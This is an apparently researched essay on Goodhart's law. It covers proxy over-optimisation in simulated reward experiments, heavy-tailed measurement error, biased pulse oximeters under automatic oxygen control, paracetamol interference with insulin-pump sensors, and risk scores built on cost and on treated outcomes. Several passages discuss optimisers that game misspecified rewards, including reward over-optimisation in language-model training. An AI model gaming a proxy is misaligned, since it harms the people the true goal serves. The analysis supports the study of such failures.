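Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in small simulated worlds: square grids, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results.

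That figure counts any fall from the peak, so it would include both versions of the feed, even though one finished ahead. Because the rewards were random, it also doesn't estimate how often a real pricing or ranking system goes wrong. Still, drops occurred without anyone designing a bad proxy, though about four runs in five had none. Small drops were much more common than large ones. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger and earlier drops. The number of states made no significant difference.

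### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still contain errors. These do little harm when they follow a bell curve, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* how much this depends on that distribution. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it, and ask whether M still tracks G among the top scorers.

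If G and ξ both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top scorers stays positive but shrinks extremely slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often, behave differently. If errors follow a power law, with a probability density proportional to x^−β, then errors of at least x average x + x/(β − 2). The larger the error a candidate needs to be selected, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average.

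Suppose that G lies between 0 and 1, that β is 4, and that the pass mark is 10. Worthless candidates (G = 0) need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass score 15 on average. Perfect candidates (G = 1) need an error of only 9, and those that pass score 14.5 on average. So among the candidates that pass, a higher score indicates lower quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong Goodhart's law. In the weak version, further selection is merely useless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to training general-purpose AI.

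Even the strong version does not always leave the operator worse off than choosing at random. In this example, stricter selection first raises the average quality of those chosen, then brings it back down to the average of the whole population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a worse result by allowing the errors to depend on the goal. If the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, the average quality of those selected can fall without limit.

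If the goal G has a heavier tail than the errors, excellent candidates are more common than extreme errors, and the measure gets more reliable at the top. If the errors have the heavier tail, the harm may still appear only under very strong selection. In one example, where the typical error was 1/256 of the typical variation in the goal, the average value of G began to fall only when the operator picked about one candidate in four million. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. This does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the errors both have light tails, and in one of the paper's examples, heavy-tailed errors still lead to over-optimisation.

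El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops produce such errors, and simulated a recommender system to illustrate this. Each item of content is a number, and users are satisfied when it is close to their current taste, which is a mixture of a fixed preference and the items they have already seen. The test for choosing an algorithm gave the fixed preference a weight of 50 instead of its true weight of 5, so it underestimated how much the content would change the user's taste. Test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, compared with the best available true score of 56,539.

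They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right because the satisfaction formula gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect match. That is more than the winner's total, so a few near-exact matches can decide the ranking. The error is realistic, though, because a test on past data cannot measure how a system will change its users unless somebody builds that effect into the test.

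### What each remedy requires someone to measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to stop the machine from changing any attribute outside the proxy. From (3, 3, 6, 6), the machine would raise A and B to 3.7 each and finish at 19.5, and every gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But enforcing this rule requires knowing when diversity or well-being has changed, and the designers left those attributes out because they were hard to measure.

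The designers could instead update the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resource. In the feed, these are the scarcest attributes. At (3, 3, 6, 6) they are revenue and engagement quality, so A + B is the right first proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four attributes have equal sensitivity, and the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of this procedure raises utility, as long as the machine wastes nothing and does not move too far between reviews. A wasteful machine might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If the designers have to plan for that, the best they can do is switch the machine off immediately.

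They can also combine the two remedies, letting the machine trade only between the most and least sensitive attributes while everything else stays fixed. In theory, this leads to the best feasible state. Neth objects that the designers would have to be able to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. The objection is strong for community well-being but weaker for something like diversity, which a site might be able to audit every few months even if measuring it for every ranking decision were impractical.

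Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping method requires one number, an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops optimisation when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be in the proxy's own direction. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within an angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

In the clinic, the angle between fees and benefit is about 16 degrees, so the threshold is about 27 per cent of the initial rate. The rate drops to about 8 per cent when the path turns along the nurse's limit, so the clinic stops there, with a benefit of 1,182 instead of 960. If its fees had matched patients' benefit exactly, but it knew only that the angle was at most 16 degrees, it would have stopped at the same point and lost nearly 7 per cent of the benefit it could have provided.

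In the simulations, early stopping prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world, largely because most runs had no drop to prevent. It is therefore mainly suitable when a drop would be disastrous. The guarantee also fails if the operator sets θ too low. The operator can estimate θ by having experts judge the true reward directly, at least occasionally. If the experts can keep supplying better approximations of the true reward, the operator can alternate between optimising the proxy and correcting it, and in theory will reach the true optimum.

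When errors are heavy-tailed, the operator needs to know how strict a selection is safe. For a bounded goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal should not be used to select much less than the top half of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They acknowledge that an operator who does not know the goal cannot calculate its correlation with anything. Extreme errors are also rare, so a sample may contain too few to reveal the tail. Averaging several measures reduces ordinary errors, but the average keeps the heaviest of their tails. Capping the measure removes the tail, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) recommends a bounded or light-tailed reward for training language models for a similar reason.

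An operator could also limit the optimiser's power without changing the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, some proxy will improve on present performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough, however little information a proxy can carry about the true goal. This theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable limit exists, but the operator still has to find it.

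The least demanding remedy is what Neth calls "chill optimization", which means stopping the optimisation when things start to get worse. Someone has to know whether things are getting better or worse, but does not have to measure the attributes, the angle or the tail. Under this rule, the feed would stop near 20 from the first starting point and near 18.8 from the second. Dantzig's diet ended in much the same way. The rule limits the loss but does not guarantee an improvement, since utility may fall from the first step.

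Even this may be too much to expect, because harm can be delayed, and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the machine, which may be helping all the while. The observer then has the same problem as the one who watched the thermostat. A site owner who judged the feed by its revenue would also see no reason to stop, because revenue is still rising in the last row of the feed's table.

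## Automatic oxygen and insulin controllers

Unlike the feed's objective, which left out diversity and well-being, a medical controller's target is something the patient needs, such as enough oxygen in the blood. But the controller acts on a sensor's estimate. If an oxygen sensor reads too high, the controller keeps the patient's blood oxygen too low while its display shows the target value.

### When the sensor has a constant bias

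Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Suppose that a ventilator adjusts a patient's oxygen with a PID controller like the heater's. Let y be the true saturation, r the setpoint and b the sensor's bias, so that the sensor reads y + b. The controller then acts on the error

e = r − (y + b).

If the loop settles, the oxygen supply stops changing. The integral term keeps growing or shrinking for as long as e is not zero, so the supply can hold steady only when e = 0. That means y + b = r, or

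y = r − b.

If an oxygen controller has a target of 94 per cent saturation and its sensor reads 3 points high, the patient's actual saturation settles at 91 per cent while the display shows 94.

Better tuning does not help, because we can also write the error as e = (r − b) − y, which is the error that a controller with a perfect sensor and a setpoint of 91 would act on. The two controllers would supply the same oxygen at every moment, whatever values they share for Kp, Ki and Kd. Improving these constants would bring the patient to 91 per cent faster and hold them there more steadily.

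Looser control would pass on less of the sensor's bias to the patient. A controller with only a proportional term might respond to each point of displayed shortfall with enough oxygen to raise saturation by two points. A patient who would be at 85 per cent without it then settles at 91 per cent with an accurate sensor and at 89 with the biased one, so the three-point bias lowers the patient's saturation by two points. If the controller responds with nine points instead of two, the patient settles at 93.1 and 90.4 respectively, a difference of 2.7 points, and adding an integral term raises the difference to the full three.

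### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Clinicians usually measure saturation with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Analysing blood drawn from an artery is more accurate, but gives only one reading per sample.

Comparisons of oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in American hospitals have found that oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. At the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, when the oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, arterial saturation was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed these results. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and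 2015, the corresponding figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

Later studies found the same pattern in less ill patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) reported more hidden low oxygen, greater bias and less consistent readings in Black patients on the general wards of veterans' hospitals. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters read an average of 4.3 points high in Black patients and 3.5 points high in white patients, so a 3-point bias is realistic. The gap between the groups was less than a point, but errors within each group had a standard deviation of 5 points. Race is therefore a poor predictor of the error in one child's reading, but even a small shift in the average moves noticeably more patients below a danger line. Hidden low oxygen affected 9.6 per cent of readings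 in Black children and 5.8 per cent in white children.

The bias also changes with saturation. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) compared five fingertip oximeter models with arterial blood measurements in 903 patients in English intensive care units. All five read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. Skin pigment can have a similar effect. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) found in live pigs that pigment made red-light absorption respond less to changes in saturation, so the oximeter's output changed less than it should have.

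This makes low targets riskier when a controller adjusts the oxygen. Suppose an oximeter is correct at 98 per cent but registers only 0.7 of each point by which saturation falls below that. A controller with a setpoint of 94 would hold the patient at 92.3, which is 1.7 points too low, and one with a setpoint of 90 would hold the patient at 86.6, which is 3.4 points too low. Patients with existing lung disease usually have lower targets. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (2024) gives 88 to 92 per cent for them and 92 to 98 per cent for others.

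Some manufacturers dispute that their own devices have the problem. Barker and Wilson, who both worked for the sensor manufacturer Masimo, lowered the oxygen saturation of 75 healthy volunteers in a laboratory. Their paper, *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022), reports average errors of −0.20 points in Black volunteers and −0.05 in white ones. This result need not conflict with the hospital data. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 2022 that other factors, including poor blood flow, explain some of the difference between patients with dark and light skin, and healthy volunteers are unlikely to have poor blood flow.

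The FDA proposed stricter tests in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 healthy people in three skin-tone groups. The average bias should differ between any two groups by less than 1.5 percentage points at saturations above 85 per cent, and by less than 3.5 points from 70 to 85 per cent. The root-mean-square error across all participants should be below 3 points. The draft is not binding, and finalising it is only a second-tier FDA priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Some devices may already meet the standard for differences between groups. Philips (2026) announced FDA clearance of a sensor whose accuracy, in the company's own tests, varied by less than half a point between light and dark skin at saturations of 85 per cent and above.

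### What the oxygen trials measured

*Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)* (Atakul, Ceylan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of automatic oxygen control on 33 children on ventilators in Turkey. A doctor chose a target range for each child's blood oxygen saturation, such as 94 to 98 per cent. The ventilator then adjusted the proportion of oxygen in the child's air using readings from a finger sensor. Each child had two hours of automatic control and two hours of manual control by staff, in random order. The median child's readings were in range for 95.7 per cent of the time under automatic control and 65.6 per cent under manual control. Under automatic control, median oxygen use was halved and staff hardly had to change the settings.

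Other randomised trials also found that automatic control kept patients in the target oxygen range for longer. In *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients*, adults spent 96.5 per cent of the time in range under automatic control and 89 per cent under manual control, although the number of dips in oxygen saturation below 88 per cent did not differ significantly. *Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* (Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 newborns and found that automatic control increased time in the target range by 32 per cent and reduced time above it by 20 per cent.

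All of these results are oximeter readings. In the Turkish trial, the same sensor drove the controller and supplied the data for judging it. A controller whose sensor read 3 points high would have scored as well as one with a perfect sensor, so time in range cannot reveal this fault.

There is much less evidence on patients' health. Atakul and colleagues did not assess it, and four hours per child would have been too short to do so. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* (2025) reports that one neonatal unit found no significant difference in development at age two between children treated before and after it introduced automatic control. A large randomised trial in extremely premature infants will compare deaths, eye disease and disability. Its *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* (2024) notes that nobody had yet studied the effect of automatic control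 on such outcomes.

Harm from oximeter bias under automatic control has also only been inferred so far. The Turkish trial enrolled no children with skin darker than type 4 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024) found that even in ordinary care, the evidence was too weak for firm conclusions about unequal harm, although patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently did worse than those without it.

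Automatic control may increase the risk. Doctors and nurses worry more about too little oxygen than too much, so they tend to let saturation run high. In the Turkish trial, the median child spent 14.2 per cent of the time in the band just above the target under manual control, but only 0.3 per cent with the controller. For most patients this is an improvement. But a patient whose oximeter reads 3 points high loses a margin that had been protecting them by accident. A trial could check this by taking arterial blood from patients with a wide range of skin colours under both kinds of control.

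### Choosing the target

A controller that holds a patient's oxygen saturation at 91 per cent instead of 94 does harm only if 91 is worse, and for many patients the best value is unknown. Premature babies are the best-studied group. Too much oxygen can contribute to retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and too little can kill.

In the 1950s, small trials led hospitals to restrict oxygen to prevent the eye disease. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* cites an estimate that restriction caused 16 deaths for every case of blindness it prevented. It also cites a pooled analysis of five early trials that found less eye disease and no increase in deaths with restricted oxygen. Hospitals can't use either estimate to choose a saturation target, because those trials predate continuous oximetry.

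Two later trials tested high targets. According to *Oxygen in the neonatal ICU* (2024), one compared 89–94 per cent with 96–99 per cent in 649 infants who already had early eye disease. The higher target made no difference to the eye disease and led to more lung problems. The other compared 91–94 per cent with 95–98 per cent and found no benefit from the higher range, and more babies in that group went home on oxygen.

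Five research groups then planned their trials together, in a collaboration called NeOProM, so that they could pool the results. *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn* describes how they randomly assigned 4,965 infants born before 28 weeks to a target of either 85–89 or 91–95 per cent. The pooled results suggest that the lower target may increase deaths and a serious bowel disease, while the higher one may increase retinopathy. *Pulse oximeter saturation target limits for preterm infants* adds that several neonatologists still doubt high targets and see conflicts between the five trials. Even with a better sensor, somebody would still have to decide how much eye disease to accept to prevent a death. Once a hospital has chosen a setpoint, the controller applies that judgement to every baby.

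Sensor bias causes trouble when it differs between the patient being treated and the patients in the trials, because the trials tested target ranges for oximeter readings, not true saturations. If the trial oximeters read 2 points high, infants in the higher group had true saturations of about 89 to 93 per cent, and their survival and eye disease resulted from those levels. A hospital that adopts the same target with similar oximeters will reproduce those true saturations.

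This supports the FDA's decision to limit differences between skin-tone groups. An oximeter that read 2 points high for everyone, with a scatter of 1.5 points, would have a root-mean-square error of 2.5 points and could pass all the draft's accuracy tests. That error would do no harm if the target came from a trial that used similar oximeters, but it might if doctors set the target by judgement, as they did for the Turkish children.

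A poorly chosen target also matters more when the system reliably reaches it. Atakul and colleagues mention a trial of oxygen targets in children in which staff aimed for 88 to 92 per cent in one group but achieved a median of 94. An automatic controller would probably have kept oxygen levels within the target range, whether that helped or harmed the children.

### Insulin pumps and paracetamol

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated pump takes readings from a sensor under the skin and adjusts how much insulin it delivers. Some pumps, including Medtronic's, use a form of PID control, so they respond to rising glucose as well as to high glucose.

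The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (2026). By Kennaway's rule for delays, a simple integral controller with a 15-minute lag could safely remove no more than about 7 per cent of an error each minute, and insulin's own delay in acting lowers that limit further. The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, only stop delivering more.

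Paracetamol (acetaminophen) can make the glucose sensor read too high. Many sensors contain an enzyme that reacts with glucose to produce hydrogen peroxide. A voltage breaks down the peroxide, and the resulting current indicates how much glucose there was. Paracetamol also releases electrons at that voltage, so the reading rises even though the glucose has not. In measurements collected in *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2025), a 1-gram oral dose raised readings by 21 mg/dL on Medtronic's Guardian REAL-Time and by 30 mg/dL on the Dexcom G4 when blood glucose was near 90 mg/dL.

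Suppose that a pump with a setpoint of 100 mg/dL relies on a sensor that reads 120 when the true value is 90. The pump calculates that glucose is 20 too high. If one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, it gives an extra 0.4 units, and the true value falls towards 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. The oxygen equation gives the same result (100 − 30 = 70), but here a high reading causes too much treatment instead of too little. The derivative term adds still more insulin at first, because the reading rises as the body absorbs the drug, just as it would after a meal. *Artificial Pancreas or Novel Beta-Cell Replacement Therapies* (2018) reports a largest error of 3.3 mmol/L, or about 59 mg/dL. If an error of that size lasted, the same pump would steer glucose towards 41, which is dangerously low.

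Newer designs have reduced the problem in some sensors. As of 2020, the affected sensors included the Dexcom G4 and G5 and Medtronic's Guardian 3, according to *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. The Dexcom G6 has a layer that blocks paracetamol at doses of up to 1 gram every six hours, and the 2025 paper gives its average error after a 1-gram dose as only 3.1 mg/dL. The same paper found no reports on the more recent Guardian 4. Intravenous paracetamol reaches higher levels in the blood, and in the case the paper describes, it made the readings rise sharply and peak after about half an hour. Vitamin C can make Abbott's FreeStyle Libre read high, and aspirin can make it read low.

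Randomised trials have nevertheless found that automated pumps keep people in the target glucose range for longer than ordinary pumps do. Even with an accurate sensor, the pumps control glucose imperfectly. The 2018 review found that users spent 17 to 29 per cent of the time above 10 mmol/L, partly because the pumps handle meals poorly. Researchers can also check the benefit without the sensor by using HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. The test would reveal a permanent bias in the sensor, but an afternoon of sensor error caused by paracetamol would hardly change the result.

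### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a dose limit that applies regardless of the sensor reading. If a pump may add no more than 0.2 units an hour to the patient's usual insulin, two hours of false readings can lower this patient's glucose by at most 20 mg/dL. Like Dantzig's cap on bouillon cubes, the limit bounds the harm from a wrong number without correcting the number. The direction of the error determines whether the limit should be a maximum or a minimum. A falsely high oximeter reading leads to too little oxygen, so that patient needs a minimum supply.

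Alarms offer limited protection because they usually depend on the same sensor as the controller. If an oximeter reads 3 points high, an alarm set for 88 per cent sounds only when true saturation falls to 85. The FDA draft recommends alarms on continuous monitors, and warnings when the signal is poor or a reading is more than 30 seconds old. These detect a sensor that has slipped off, but not one that reads too high while otherwise working normally.

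An alarm on the amount of oxygen the controller supplies can also help staff notice a decline early. If a patient's lungs get worse, a good controller supplies more oxygen and the saturation reading barely moves, just as the boiler in Friedman's house keeps the indoor temperature steady. Staff who watch only the saturation may therefore miss the decline.

Finding a bias requires a second measurement by another method. If an arterial sample shows 91 per cent when the oximeter shows 94, the doctor can raise the target to 97, and the controller will hold the patient's arterial saturation near 94. Doctors could also adjust targets by group. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* mentions an older study in which a target of 92 per cent was reliable for white patients and 95 per cent for Black patients. But if individual errors vary as much as they did in the hospitalised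 children, a group correction would leave many patients' oxygen levels too high or too low.

A correction based on one blood sample can also become outdated. In the veterans' hospitals, after an oximeter reading closely matched arterial blood, later normal readings were safer to rely on for white patients than for Black patients, because Black patients' readings were less consistent. Black patients would need more frequent blood samples for the same protection.

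Calibrating a glucose sensor while a drug is distorting its readings can reverse the error. If a user calibrates the sensor against an accurate finger-prick test while paracetamol is raising the reading by 30 mg/dL, the sensor will read 30 mg/dL too low once the drug has cleared. An insulin pump with a setpoint of 100 mg/dL will then hold the patient at 130 mg/dL. *Dynamic Interference Testing* (2025) warns that calibrating during such interference can lead to long periods of high glucose.

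## Patient risk scores built on cost and on treated outcomes

A patient risk score can be harder to check than a biased oximeter. A blood sample can expose the oximeter's error in measuring oxygen saturation, but a risk score may predict its target accurately even when the target is a poor guide to what the patient needs.

### Spending as a measure of need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The claims data covered diagnoses,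 procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital treated this prediction as a risk score, automatically putting patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile and asking their doctors to consider them if they scored above the 55th.

Outside researchers rarely see how such products work. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. This let them compare the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

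The reason is that spending is confounded by access to care. It depends on how ill people are, but also on whether they can get time off work and transport to a clinic, whether they trust their doctors, and what those doctors offer them. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this shortfall, because Black patients had more illnesses and so cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540.

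### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The software did its stated task of predicting spending well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among those in the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Testing whether the score predicted spending equally well for both groups would therefore have revealed almost no problem.

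The unequal treatment results from predicting cost accurately. Suppose one group of patients generates $1,000 of spending per illness and another, with poorer access to care, generates $750. A perfect prediction of cost gives the same score, $3,000, to a patient with three illnesses in the first group and a patient with four in the second. A more powerful model would only match these scores more closely, just as better tuning makes an oxygen controller reach the wrong saturation faster.

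Extra data can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show when a model that predicts a proxy should leave out an input. One such case is when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Their main example is arrests as a proxy for crime, but the same reasoning applies to spending as a proxy for medical need. Suppose two patients cost the same last year, but one lives far from any hospital. The distant patient probably had to be sicker to reach the same cost, and so probably needs more care next year, but will probably cost less because the hospital is still far away. Adding distance to the model therefore improves its prediction of cost but lowers that patient's risk score when it should rise. More data would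 generally help if the proxy differed from the true outcome only by random noise.

### Changing the label

A model's label is the outcome it is trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. The table shows the share of each outcome that belonged to the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, and the share of those patients who were Black.

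| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the scores worse at predicting spending, and the group's share of total costs fell from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent.

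The study's best-known estimate is much larger and comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its predictions. The 26.7 per cent is therefore a better guide to the effect a new label could have at that hospital.

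Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer. The last page of their paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes the response. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with no other change to the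 model. The two sides planned to include improvements in a future version. The paper does not report whether any patient's health improved.

A health label based on diagnoses may miss illnesses in people with poor access to care, because patients usually have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. A count of illnesses also does not measure how much the programme would help someone. Both the cost label and the health label depend on hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

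### Was cost a mistake?

Predicting cost was a mistake for a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients. Ted made a similar mistake when he left race out of his hiring software and still got biased choices. The manufacturer was willing to change the prediction label, which suggests that it also considered predicting cost a mistake.

But payers also run these programmes to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted costs.

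Yet total cost was a poor target even for a payer that cared only about savings. The programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so they save little on a patient whose treatment is expensive but unavoidable. In the table, a payer that switched from total to avoidable costs would select patients who account for 21.5 per cent of avoidable costs instead of 18.7, and the share of Black patients would rise from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. On these figures, a little over half of the difference in that share between the cost label and the health label arose because total cost was a poor measure of possible savings. The rest, from 21.0 to 26.7 per cent, reflects a conflict of interest, because a payer has no financial reason to choose patients who are sicker but offer smaller savings.

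### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

Replacing cost with a medical outcome still leaves problems, because medical outcomes depend on treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that aimed to reduce hospital admissions for pneumonia. A model would predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

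One of the programs under test produced simple rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. As in the thermostat example, effective control hid the underlying danger, in this case the danger that asthma poses to patients with pneumonia.

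A hypothetical example shows what would have happened if hospitals had acted on the rule. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 30 per cent without it, and that a hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent. A model fitted to the old records gives asthmatic patients a risk of 5 per cent, so the hospital sends them home. Of every 1,000, 300 now die instead of 50. If the hospital refits the model on these new patients alone, the predicted risk rises to 30 per cent and asthmatic patients go back to intensive care. Their death rate returns to 5 per cent, and the next refit sends them home again. Each model accurately summarises the records it learned from but wrongly predicts what will happen once the hospital acts on it.

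The researchers' most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers rejected the networks because, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma error, they could not see what else a network had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to predict a low risk for them, and doctors using it might have sent them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but it gives each characteristic a visible weight that a person can change.

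Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each characteristic, plus a few for pairs of characteristics. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It again showed asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw any of these curves, but a redrawn asthma curve depends on the expert's judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. Removing asthma from the data and refitting may not eliminate the pattern, since a related symptom such as wheezing could carry part of it.

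Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers but says it must be repaired before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do under the usual care, whereas a doctor who is considering sending a patient home needs to know how the patient will do without that care.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

The asthma model's failure would have been visible, because the deaths would have contradicted its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies harmful models whose predictions match the outcomes.

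In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because those tumours are more deadly. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

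Suppose that there are 100 patients of each kind and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours:

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die under the new policy, but the model now appears better at predicting who will survive. Its AUC rises because the two groups have moved further apart.

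With two groups of patients, this result is guaranteed if the hospital used to treat everyone, it now withholds treatment from the group with worse predicted outcomes, and the treatment helps that group without harming the other. The model's accuracy on past data makes no difference, because an excellent model and a poor one can do the same damage if they lead the hospital to withhold treatment from the same people.

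Conversely, if the hospital had originally treated nobody and then used the model to start treating fast-growing tumours, survival in that group would have risen from 20 to 40, while the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. Managers who judged the model by its AUC would therefore keep the policy that costs lives and drop the one that saves them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which software warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop. Staff give fluids and a steroid, the pressure holds, and the successful warning looks like a false alarm.

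Calibration is a more useful check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20 per cent of them survive under the new policy, so checking calibration would reveal a change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed no treatment that mattered. But a model that saves lives also loses its calibration, so the hospital still has to check whether outcomes improved or worsened, and why.

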